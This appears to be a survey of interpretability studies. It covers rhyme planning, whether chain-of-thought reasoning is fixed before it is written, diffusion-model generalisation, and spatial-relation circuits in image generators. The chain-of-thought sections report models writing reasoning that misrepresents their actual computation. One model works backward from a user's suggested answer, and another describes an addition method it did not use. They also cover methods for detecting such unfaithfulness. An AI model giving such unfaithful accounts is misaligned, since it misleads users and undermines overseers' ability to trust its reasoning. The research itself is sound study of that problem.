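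Maar and colleagues test for backward planning by removing a couplet's first line and the last word of its second line, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. For example, they check whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" still produces "trick" or a word that rhymes with it. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from one billion parameters up.

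Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested planning one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it was correct, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the coming noun affected the choice of article. Setting them to zero made the models worse on the "an" sentences, and multiplying them by five corrected many failures, even in the mid-sized models. These interventions had a much weaker effect when all other features were frozen. The noun features therefore work largely through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", which rules out the simpler explanation that "accountant" and "an" merely have similar directions.

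On couplets, the largest Qwen-3 model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. Its attribution graphs show a process close to improvisation, in which the model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Toward the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, which the researchers count as forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but under the same steering, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the altered line than from the original, so they conclude that there is little backward planning.

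The two tests of backward planning differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word. The first line and the steering are both strong cues to the rhyme and could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both cues, so their test can detect weaker preparation.

Both teams also found that the preparation tends to come late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that recovered between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that prepared a short phrase, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". In these open models,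 the evidence is considerably better for preparing a phrase than for planning a whole line.

### Stored at the newline, or used there?

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished between whether a researcher can decode the rhyme from a position and whether the model uses what is stored there. Earlier work often conflated the two. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

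For the first question, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word after the newline. As a control, they trained probes to predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, roughly the length of a line, and these did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the larger models have unusual information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But the models could get this information just by attending to the word before the newline, and they might never use it.

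For the second question Ma and Rui used a method called activation patching. They paired first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", copied activations from the second run into the first, and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". These are the rates when they replaced all layers at one position:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
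|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3 27B was the only model whose rhyme depended on the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyme depended on the last word up to about layer 30 and on the newline after that. The newline's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads that copy from the last word to the newline were enough to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time. The intervals are wide because there were only five pairs of lines.

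Much of the conflict between "universal" planning and planning in a single model comes from different interpretations of similar measurements. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui did not test. Both teams found that almost any model's rhyme can be changed by steering at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of forward planning, while Ma and Rui think the model is looking back at the word it has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's reading seems more natural, because an improvising model would also have to consult that word. Changing the rhyme there can distinguish planning from improvisation only if the words between that position and the rhyme also change appropriately.

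Other differences are in the models themselves. Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3 27B move information about the rhyme to the newline and use it there, while Llama-3.1 70B doesn't. Size alone can't explain this, since the Llama model is almost eight times as large as Gemma2 9B. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning may develop slowly partly because of how pretraining works. A model that fails to prepare for a word still receives the correct preceding text at the next step, so it never has to continue from its own badly prepared line. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan, though they did not test this.

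### Reasoning written toward an answer

Chat models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model has settled on an answer before it writes the reasoning, it could write reasoning that leads to that answer, much as Haiku wrote its line to end in "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku worked backward from an answer the user had suggested. The problem was to calculate the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, because the next step was to multiply by 5. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers,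 its reasoning consistently arrived at those instead.

When Haiku was given a problem it could do, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, and it kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The same model's chain of thought can therefore describe its computation in one case and misrepresent it in another. However, the researchers built the cosine problem with a clear guess about what they would find, and their graphs don't explain why the model attended to the suggestion.

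A model can also give a misleading explanation without being given a hint. After Haiku had answered 36+59 in one word, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the result. It described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph for its answer showed the usual parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size. The model learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

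### Is the answer fixed before the reasoning starts?

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this in five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. At the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning, they used a probe to predict whether it would eventually answer yes or no. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

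| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On anachronisms, the probe's AUC was 0.999. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.88, because the model answered wrongly about 12% of the time, so this probe must also have predicted the model's mistakes. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved the model's accuracy most. This suggests that the model worked out part of the answer to those questions while writing.

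An answer that a probe can predict may still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead replaced it with mistaken reasoning that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task. The models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning, but contrary reasoning could still change it.

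Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which often reversed the answer and did so more effectively than equally large changes in unrelated directions. The reasoning then sometimes included a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Because the researchers steered at every token after the prompt, the reversals show that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model's state before the reasoning determined it. Steering rarely changed the answer in a reasoning model, one trained to write long deliberations. Cox and colleagues regard that result as corroboration, but it only weakly supports extending their causal claim to such models.

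Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger effects in reasoning models deciding a different question, whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before generation, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the reversal. Whether to call a tool may be clear from the request alone, so this decision is probably closer to spotting an anachronism than to logical deduction.

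A model's early leaning can also differ from its final answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, so only driving makes sense, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk", compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" for 5 of 6 runs that ended in "drive".

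Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long deliberation occasionally overrides it late. Nine of the ten correct answers did come with thinking mode on. Still, if the oracle reads "walk" immediately before the model recommends driving, it can't be reading a final decision. It may be detecting only that a short distance favors walking. The oracle's answers also depended on how the question was worded. At the recommendation itself, it answered "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when Jo offered it the two options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open question.

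### Comparing the text with the computation

Predicting an answer early doesn't show whether each sentence of the reasoning corresponds to a step inside the model. Attribution graphs could help, but a long chain of thought would need very many of them. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the work by selecting a few tokens in each sentence. They prefer tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would most change the rest of the sentence and the text after it. They build a small attribution graph around these tokens and use a neural network to compress it into a vector. They compute a second vector for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations over its tokens.

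This gives two versions of the whole chain of thought, one based on the graphs and one on the averages. In each version, the sentences are nodes linked by order and similarity. The method then calculates how closely the two versions can be matched, counting differences in both the sentences and the links. A poor match counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets.

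The score still falls short of explaining how the model reached its answer. Both versions come from the model's activations, so the score doesn't directly compare the meaning of a sentence with the computation behind it. The datasets' labels for unfaithful reasoning rely on signs an observer can see, because nobody has a complete record of the model's internal process. A high score can therefore identify a suspect chain of thought, but unlike the Haiku graph, it can't show that the model got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5.

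## Why do diffusion models produce new images and not copies of their training data?

For any finite training set, the denoiser that best meets the training objective has an exact formula. A diffusion model that used this denoiser would produce only copies of its training images. Trained diffusion models sometimes copy, but most of their images are new, so they must fall short of the training objective in some useful way.

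### The best denoiser can only copy

If the only possible clean images are the training images x₁ to xₙ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the weighted average that the best denoiser returns is (leaving out the scaling factor)

D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Take a training set of two images with one pixel each, −1 and +1. For a noisy value x, the weight of +1 is exp(2x/σ²) times the weight of −1, and the average works out to

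D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

At x = 0.3, the denoiser returns 0.29 when σ is 1, 0.83 when σ is 0.5, and almost exactly 1 when σ is 0.2. As the noise level falls, its output changes from a blurry average of the training images to a single training image. With a deterministic sampler, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, so the model never produces 0.4, even if that would be a good image.

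The same happens with full-sized pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe it as positive feedback in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image receives more weight, and the next step moves the picture more strongly toward it.

### Two pixels are enough for a new image

Now suppose there are two training images of two pixels each, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The best denoiser uses both pixels and returns the same value for each, tanh((x₁ + x₂)/σ²). For the noisy image (0.8, −0.3) at σ = 0.5, that value is 0.96, and sampling ends at (+1, +1).

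Suppose instead that the estimate for each pixel can depend only on that pixel. The best denoiser under this restriction returns tanh(x₁/σ²) and tanh(x₂/σ²), here 1.00 and −0.83. Sampling ends at (+1, −1), which is not in the training set. Half of all random starting points lead to an image like this one, whose two pixels have opposite signs.

This denoiser performs as well as its restriction allows, so the new images don't come from poor training. But new images aren't necessarily plausible. With 100 pixels instead of two, the same denoiser could produce 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, nearly all of which would look like static. A theory of diffusion models has to explain which restriction real networks have and why it leads to plausible pictures.

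### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli propose two restrictions that come from convolution. The first, locality, means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a limited patch around it, because convolutional filters are small. The second, translation equivariance, means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere in the image. The network therefore has no direct information about where in the image a patch lies.

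The best denoiser under these restrictions is still a weighted average, but each pixel p now has its own weights:

D(p) = Σ_q W(q) · c(q), with W(q) proportional to exp(−‖x_p − aₜ · q‖² / 2σₜ²)

Here x_p is the noisy patch around p, q is a patch from a training image, and c(q) is the pixel at the center of q. The weights sum to one. The restrictions determine which patches enter the sum:

| Denoiser | What it compares the noisy input with | What it can generate |
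|---|---|---|
| Ideal score machine | whole training images | copies |
| Equivariant score machine | whole training images in every shifted position | shifted copies |
| Local score machine | training patches from the same position | new combinations, with every patch in its original place |
| Equivariant local score machine | training patches from any position | new combinations, with patches in new places |

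Kamb and Ganguli also prove that the two local machines converge to images they call locally consistent patch mosaics. Every pixel in such an image has exactly the value at the center of the available training patch closest to the pixel's surroundings. If the training set is one black image and one white image and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels, every pixel must have the majority color of its patch. A straight edge between black and white satisfies this, because a pixel on the edge shares its color with six of the nine pixels in its patch. The corner pixel of a black square matches only four of nine, so the mosaics can't contain sharp corners.

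Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the theory in two ways to compare it with trained networks. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which lets them locate pixels near a border, so in the adjusted theory border patches can match only training patches with the same border. The patch size also changes during generation, from large at the start to 3 by 3 in the last steps. The theory doesn't predict these sizes, so the researchers chose the size that best matched the trained network at each noise level.

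They then used the theory and the network to generate images from the same starting noise, and compared each pair pixel by pixel. The table gives each network's median r² over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. The baseline is the ideal score machine, which only copies training images.

| Dataset | ResNet: local theory | ResNet: copying | U-Net: local theory | U-Net: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
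| CIFAR10 (objects) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The equivariant machine gave the better fit in most cases, but the U-Net trained on faces matched the version in which patches stay in place better (0.90 against 0.85). Kamb and Ganguli's explanation is that the U-Net's estimate for a pixel can depend on the whole image, including the borders, and therefore on the pixel's position. Position is informative in CelebA because the eyes and mouths are always in about the same place. The ResNet, a plain eight-layer convolutional network, can use at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32-by-32 image for each estimate.

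These results are unusually strong because the theory predicts individual images and needs no training. On FashionMNIST, however, the simple copying baseline reaches 0.80 for the U-Net, so 0.93 there is less impressive than 0.90 on CIFAR10. Kamb and Ganguli also joined the opposite edges of the image to remove information about borders. Both the theory and the network then produced textures instead of well-formed digits, although the median r² on MNIST fell to 0.77.

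*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) independently supports the patch-based explanation. It found that averages over training patches match trained denoisers better than the ideal denoiser does, except at high noise levels. As in Kamb and Ganguli's work, the best patch size shrank as the noise fell.

The theory explains what function the network computes, but it doesn't identify the features or circuits that compute it. A trained network probably doesn't compare its input with every training patch, so its layers must approximate the weighted average in some other way.

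### Three-legged trousers

AI-generated pictures are notorious for hands with too many fingers. The local theory attributes extra fingers and limbs to the small patches used at the end of generation. In Kamb and Ganguli's models, these patches are less than about five pixels wide during the last third of the process. Two parts of the image further apart than that can each develop into a leg, because at that stage neither part's estimate depends on how many legs the picture already has. The picture can therefore have the wrong number of legs even though each one is locally consistent with the training images.

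The networks trained on FashionMNIST produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the theory predicted the same mistakes from the same starting noise. This match is much stronger evidence for the theory than a general resemblance would be, but it comes from tiny pictures of clothes. Nobody has shown in this way that the extra fingers in a large image generator's pictures have the same cause.

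Large generators also have self-attention, which violates the theory's main assumption by letting distant parts of an image exchange information. Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on a public U-Net with self-attention, trained on CIFAR10. The local theory predicted the network's images with a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for a theory that assumes copying. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from part of the predicted mosaic, often separating it from the rest and smoothing the background.

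If attention produces this coherence, removing a network's attention layers should make it produce the mosaic instead. Kamb and Ganguli didn't run that test. They also reused the patch sizes from the ResNet, so part of the gap between 0.77 and the earlier figures may come from a poor choice of sizes. Attention plausibly explains the global coherence, but the evidence so far is a comparison by eye.

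### Does locality come from the network or from the data?

Diffusion transformers also produce new images, even though they have no convolutional layers to force them to be local. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that networks learn locality because of the correlations between pixels in the training images.

The best linear denoiser shows how this works. It estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of noisy pixels, and nothing in its design favors neighbors. Take two pixels that each have a variance of 1. These are the weights in the best linear estimate of the first pixel:

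| Correlation of the two pixels | Noise level σ | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

In photographs, neighboring pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so. The weights therefore concentrate on a neighborhood, which shrinks as the noise falls, just as Kamb and Ganguli observed in trained networks.

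Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel affects the output at the center of the image. A U-Net, a diffusion transformer and a linear denoiser showed nearly the same pattern when trained on the same data. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of aligned portraits, the region of influence contained the outline of a face and was not a compact patch.

In their most convincing test, Lukoianov and colleagues added a W-shaped correlation to the training images, and the trained model's region of influence took on that shape. This should not have happened if convolution alone caused locality. They also built a formula-based denoiser from the correlations in the training data, and it matched a trained network's scores better than earlier formulas with hand-designed patches did.

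The correlations still can't be the whole explanation. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied training images, and one that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Since the training data was the same, it can't explain these differences. The size of the patch can't fully explain the results either, because using fewer channels made the faces blurry without changing the patch size.

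Levine and Weiss also tried fully connected networks, which have no locality built in. A network with 1,000 units in its narrowest layer copied the 1,000 training images, while networks with 500 or 100 units produced new images. Restrictions other than locality can therefore prevent copying too. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model works well only if the restrictions of its architecture suit the data. That seems right, though they judged their samples by eye and used a training set small enough to make copying easy.

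### Two networks that learned the same faces

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) split a collection of faces into two sets with no images in common, trained a U-Net on each, and generated images from both networks starting from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each network copied its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but had distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost identical faces, which did not resemble images in either training set.

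At that point the result hardly depends on which faces the network was trained on. This is stronger evidence of generalization than a low error on unseen images, because it requires both networks to have learned nearly the same distribution. The result could be compatible with patch mosaics, since two large collections of faces contain similar patches, but the patch theory doesn't predict how many images are needed.

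Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain the agreement by a preference that the networks share. Near a given noisy image y, their denoiser acts like

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ · ⟨y, eₖ⟩ · eₖ

The denoiser splits the image into patterns eₖ, multiplies each by a factor λₖ and adds the results. A good denoiser mostly keeps the patterns that contain more signal than noise. If a pattern has a squared signal of s² and the noise variance is σ², the ideal factor is s²/(s² + σ²), so a pattern keeps 80% of its size when s² is four times σ² and about 9% when s² is a tenth of σ².

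In the trained networks, the patterns were waves that followed the contours in the image and filled the smooth regions between them. The researchers call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. They change with each noisy image, whereas the linear denoiser in the previous section uses the same patterns for every image.

If networks prefer these patterns whatever the data, they should do worse on images that require different ones. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this on artificial images. On images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, for which such waves are known to be nearly ideal, the networks performed nearly as well as possible. On images that varied in only a few ways and required other patterns, the networks learned most of the right patterns but also kept some unnecessary waves. Correlations in the data can't explain these waves, because the best denoiser for that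 data would have removed them.

### Stopping before memorization sets in

The standard U-Net can in principle copy its training images, but whether it does also depends on how long it trains. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* by following U-Nets as they trained on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grayscale faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

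A network with four million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many images it was trained on. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image. By that rule, copying would start at about 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and at three million with 10,000. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which the network makes good pictures without copying.

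Copying still began at a time proportional to the number of training images when the researchers used the whole training set at every step, so that every network had processed each of its images equally often. Processing each image less often therefore does not explain why networks with more images start copying later.

One explanation is that copying requires a very jagged function. In the one-pixel example, the denoiser tanh(x/σ²) has a slope of 1/σ² at zero, which is 100 when σ is 0.1. The ideal denoiser for a large training set needs similarly sharp transitions between all the images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and at low noise the smooth part of the ideal solution is close to what they would learn from unlimited data. They learn the part specific to the training set much later.

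Only this account predicts that the same network, trained on the same data, will first generate new images and later copy its training images. It doesn't predict what the new images look like, so it works best together with an account of the network's inductive biases. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, Bonnaire and colleagues expect no copying even after unlimited training, because the network can't represent a function jagged enough to copy the images. With a smaller training set, whether the model copies depends on when training stops. Earlier studies found that even large systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduce some of their training images.

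### A diffusion model that learned to add

None of these accounts explains how a model could follow a rule. A patch mosaic can contain a well-formed letter, but local consistency doesn't determine whether it is the right letter. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies rule-following in a small diffusion transformer that does sums with pictures of letters.

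The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives pictures of two letters and must generate a picture of the letter for their sum. Counting starts again from 0 after 22, so F (5) plus T (19) makes 24, which becomes 1, and the correct picture is a B. The researchers trained on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They treated F+T and T+F as one pair, so the model couldn't get a test answer by swapping the letters of a training pair.

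In the first experiment, every letter always had the same picture and the model had one transformer layer. It quickly memorized the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply to almost 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Bonnaire and colleagues saw the reverse order, but they measured memorization of what training images look like, while this experiment measured memorization of which letter goes with which pair.

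After the jump, the model represented the numbers as angles on a circle with 23 equal steps. F is at 78.3 degrees and T at 297.4 degrees. Together they make 375.7 degrees, which is one full turn and 15.7 degrees, the position of B. The network can't add angles directly, but it can combine their sines and cosines with the standard identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

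where w is 2πk/23 and k is the number of turns the circle makes over the 23 letters. The model used k = 1, 3, 7 and 9.

The attention part of the layer computes the products by multiplying a vector from each letter by an attention weight. Both the vectors and the weights varied with the letters as sines and cosines of these angles. At the input to the MLP's nonlinear function, the single sines and cosines had mostly disappeared, and products of two of them dominated.

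Other periodic patterns could also contain products, so Kim and colleagues checked for the exact combination given by the identities. They estimated the directions in the activations that correspond to the correct output picture and measured how far the activations pointed along them for every pair of letters. The identities accounted for 87% to 96% of the variation. For the cosine with k = 1, the two products had coefficients of 138,910 and −139,849, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the first identity requires. This is close to a full description of the algorithm, but a fit to measured activations doesn't by itself prove that the output depends on them.

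In a second experiment, each letter had 256 different handwritten pictures. The one-layer model failed, even when the researchers made it wider. It reached 94% accuracy on the test pairs after they added another MLP before the attention part. The added MLP grouped the pictures by letter, which gave the attention part consistent inputs.

The researchers also intervened during generation by replacing the unfinished picture with a noisy picture of a wrong letter and letting the sampler continue. Early on, the model could still correct the letter, but from step 20 of 50 onward it never did. The circular representation also broke down during generation. Across several versions of the task, the step at which it broke down fastest closely tracked the step at which correction failed completely (R² = 0.84).

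Kim and colleagues conclude that the model does the arithmetic first and then refines the picture. The fading of the circle is better evidence for this than the failed corrections are. Little noise is left late in generation, so the sampler might be unable to turn one letter into another even if the network were still computing the correct sum.

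## How do the words of a prompt become objects, colors and positions in an image?

Unlike the letter-adding model, which received its inputs as pictures, a text-to-image model has to turn a phrase such as "red square above blue circle" into two shapes with the right colors in the right places. Image generators have improved faster at drawing single objects than at arranging several. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on this task alone to find out how a model can get the arrangement right.

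### Two heads for two shapes

The training set had 10,000 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, each with a red and a blue shape on a gray background. The captions described eight spatial relations in several wordings and often left out the colors. The main model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, treats the picture as a grid of 8 by 8 positions, and receives the text only through cross-attention.

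In one version, each token had a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the caption. The random vectors contain no information about a word's meaning or its neighbors, so the image model had to learn to combine the words itself. It arranged the shapes correctly in 84% of pictures. Without the position code, "square above circle" and "circle above square" are the same input to the model, and accuracy was 21%.

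To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues averaged the attention between categories, for example from the image positions inside the first-named shape to the relation word. For that pair one head stood out, head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8). It is active from the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise, so its query can hardly depend on anything except where an image position lies. The model gives each position s a fixed vector p(s) that encodes its row and column. If this vector dominates the query, the match between a position and a relation word is

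match(s, word) = (W_Q · p(s)) · (W_K · v(word))

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and v(word) is the word's vector after a small learned projection. The product depends only on weights and fixed vectors, so the researchers could calculate it without generating a picture. For "above", it rose smoothly from the bottom of the grid to the top, and for the other relations it rose in the corresponding direction. During generation, the head's attention map for "below and to the right" was close to the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

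A softmax over the caption's tokens turns these matches into attention weights. In a made-up example, the query is the position's height, from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The key is 2 for "above" and 0 for the other four words of "red square above blue circle".

| Image position | Match with "above" | Attention to "above" |
|---|---|---|
| top | 2 | 65% |
| middle | 0 | 20% |
| bottom | −2 | 3% |

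Positions near the top therefore receive most of what the head copies from "above", which marks them as the place for the first-named shape. If "below" had a key of −2, the same head would mark the bottom instead.

Head 3 in layer 4 (L4H3) fills in the shape. It is most active somewhat later, around steps 4 to 8 of 14. Positions where a shape is forming attend to the word for that shape ("square" or "circle"), whatever relation the caption describes and whichever shape it names first.

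L4H3 needs to distinguish the positions for the two shapes, and the mark from L2H8 could supply that information. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving L4H3 artificial image positions that consisted only of the position code and, in some places, the output of L2H8. The marked positions attended to "square". They saw no clear pattern when they left out the marks.

They also removed the heads from the working model. Without L2H8's attention to the relation words, the share of pictures with the right arrangement fell from 67% to 33%. Without L4H3's attention to the shape words, the share with the right shapes fell from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads made little difference.

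The scoring counts any position more than 8 pixels higher as "above", so two shapes placed at random would pass about 30% of the time. The fall to 33% therefore suggests that the model lost nearly all control over position. Shape accuracy fell much less, so other heads probably carry some information about shape too. The baseline of 67% is well below the 84% from the larger evaluation, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

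Similar relation heads appeared in two smaller models with six layers. A three-layer model had none, and it arranged the shapes correctly in fewer than 10% of pictures.

### When one word carries the whole sentence

Instead of random vectors, many working image generators use T5, a pretrained language model whose attention adds information from the rest of the sentence to each word's vector. When Wang and colleagues trained the same image model with T5, it reached almost the same accuracy (81%), but they found no attention head that clearly linked image positions to the relation word.

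They then masked one caption token at a time. Masking the relation word had little effect. Masking the second shape word, "circle" in the example, lowered accuracy on shapes, shape-color pairings and relations by 50%. Masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%. T5 had already copied the relation into the embeddings of the shape words, mainly the second, and the image model got it from those embeddings.

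Wang and colleagues approximated the vector of that word as a sum:

v ≈ average + v(second shape) + v(its color) + v(first shape) + v(relation)

In T5's output, the relation accounts for about 12% of the variation between captions and the second shape for 38%. After the image model's learned projection, the relation accounts for 21% and the second shape for 15%, so training has amplified the relation. One attention head (L3H7) combines the relation part of the projected vector with the position codes to produce the same kind of slope as L2H8.

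The researchers also changed the relation without changing the caption. For "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the "lower left" vector from the vector of "square" and added three times the "lower right" vector. The circle moved to the lower right of the square, and both shapes kept their colors. This shows that the image model uses the relation stored in the shape word. Masking alone could not show this, because it also removes everything else stored in that word.

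Wang and colleagues then exposed a weakness by adding the word "the" before the second shape in the caption, a wording the models had not seen in training. The table shows how often the largest models got the relation right after this change. CLIP is another common pretrained text encoder.

| Text encoder | Caption as in training | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
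| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

With T5, the shapes and colors stayed correct and only the arrangement became less accurate. The added word changes T5's vector for the second shape, and part of that change lies along the directions that the image model uses to determine relations. Over a balanced set of captions, the first shape was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, when the average offset should have been about zero.

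Wang and colleagues attribute this brittleness to reading the relation and the object from a single vector. Their results for CLIP suggest that this isn't enough to cause it. The CLIP model also depends mainly on the second shape word and has heads that produce slopes, yet adding "the" did not hurt its performance. Much must depend on how far adding a harmless word moves the vector in a particular encoder.

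### Where a large model finds the object

The same tools gave a less tidy result on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model with a similar design. It arranged only 8 of 30 pairs of objects with any reliability. For "A dog is on the left of a human", masking located most of the spatial information in the relation word and some in the nouns. A search of the weights found three heads whose query-key products form slopes, but these are only candidates because the search does not show that the model uses them.

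In generators with joint attention, the text positions also change from layer to layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that prompt information takes a less direct path in Qwen-Image than it would if image positions attended to the prompt's words again in every layer, as one would expect. Qwen-Image uses a chat model as its text encoder, which puts the prompt inside a chat template. The image model receives the prompt followed by five template tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's.

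For the prompt "An apple", 23% of the attention from image positions went to the five template tokens and 2% to the two words. On 553 short test prompts, the shares were 19% and 4.6%. With prompts of about 82 tokens, the words together received more attention than the template, but a single template token still received about seven times as much as a single word.

The template tokens contain almost nothing about the object when they enter the image model. Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, and the resulting pictures had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals. They conclude from further interventions that the template tokens acquire the object's identity inside the image model. In the first block, information passes from the prompt's words to the image positions. In the second, the template tokens receive the object's identity from the image positions,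 and later blocks get it from the template tokens.

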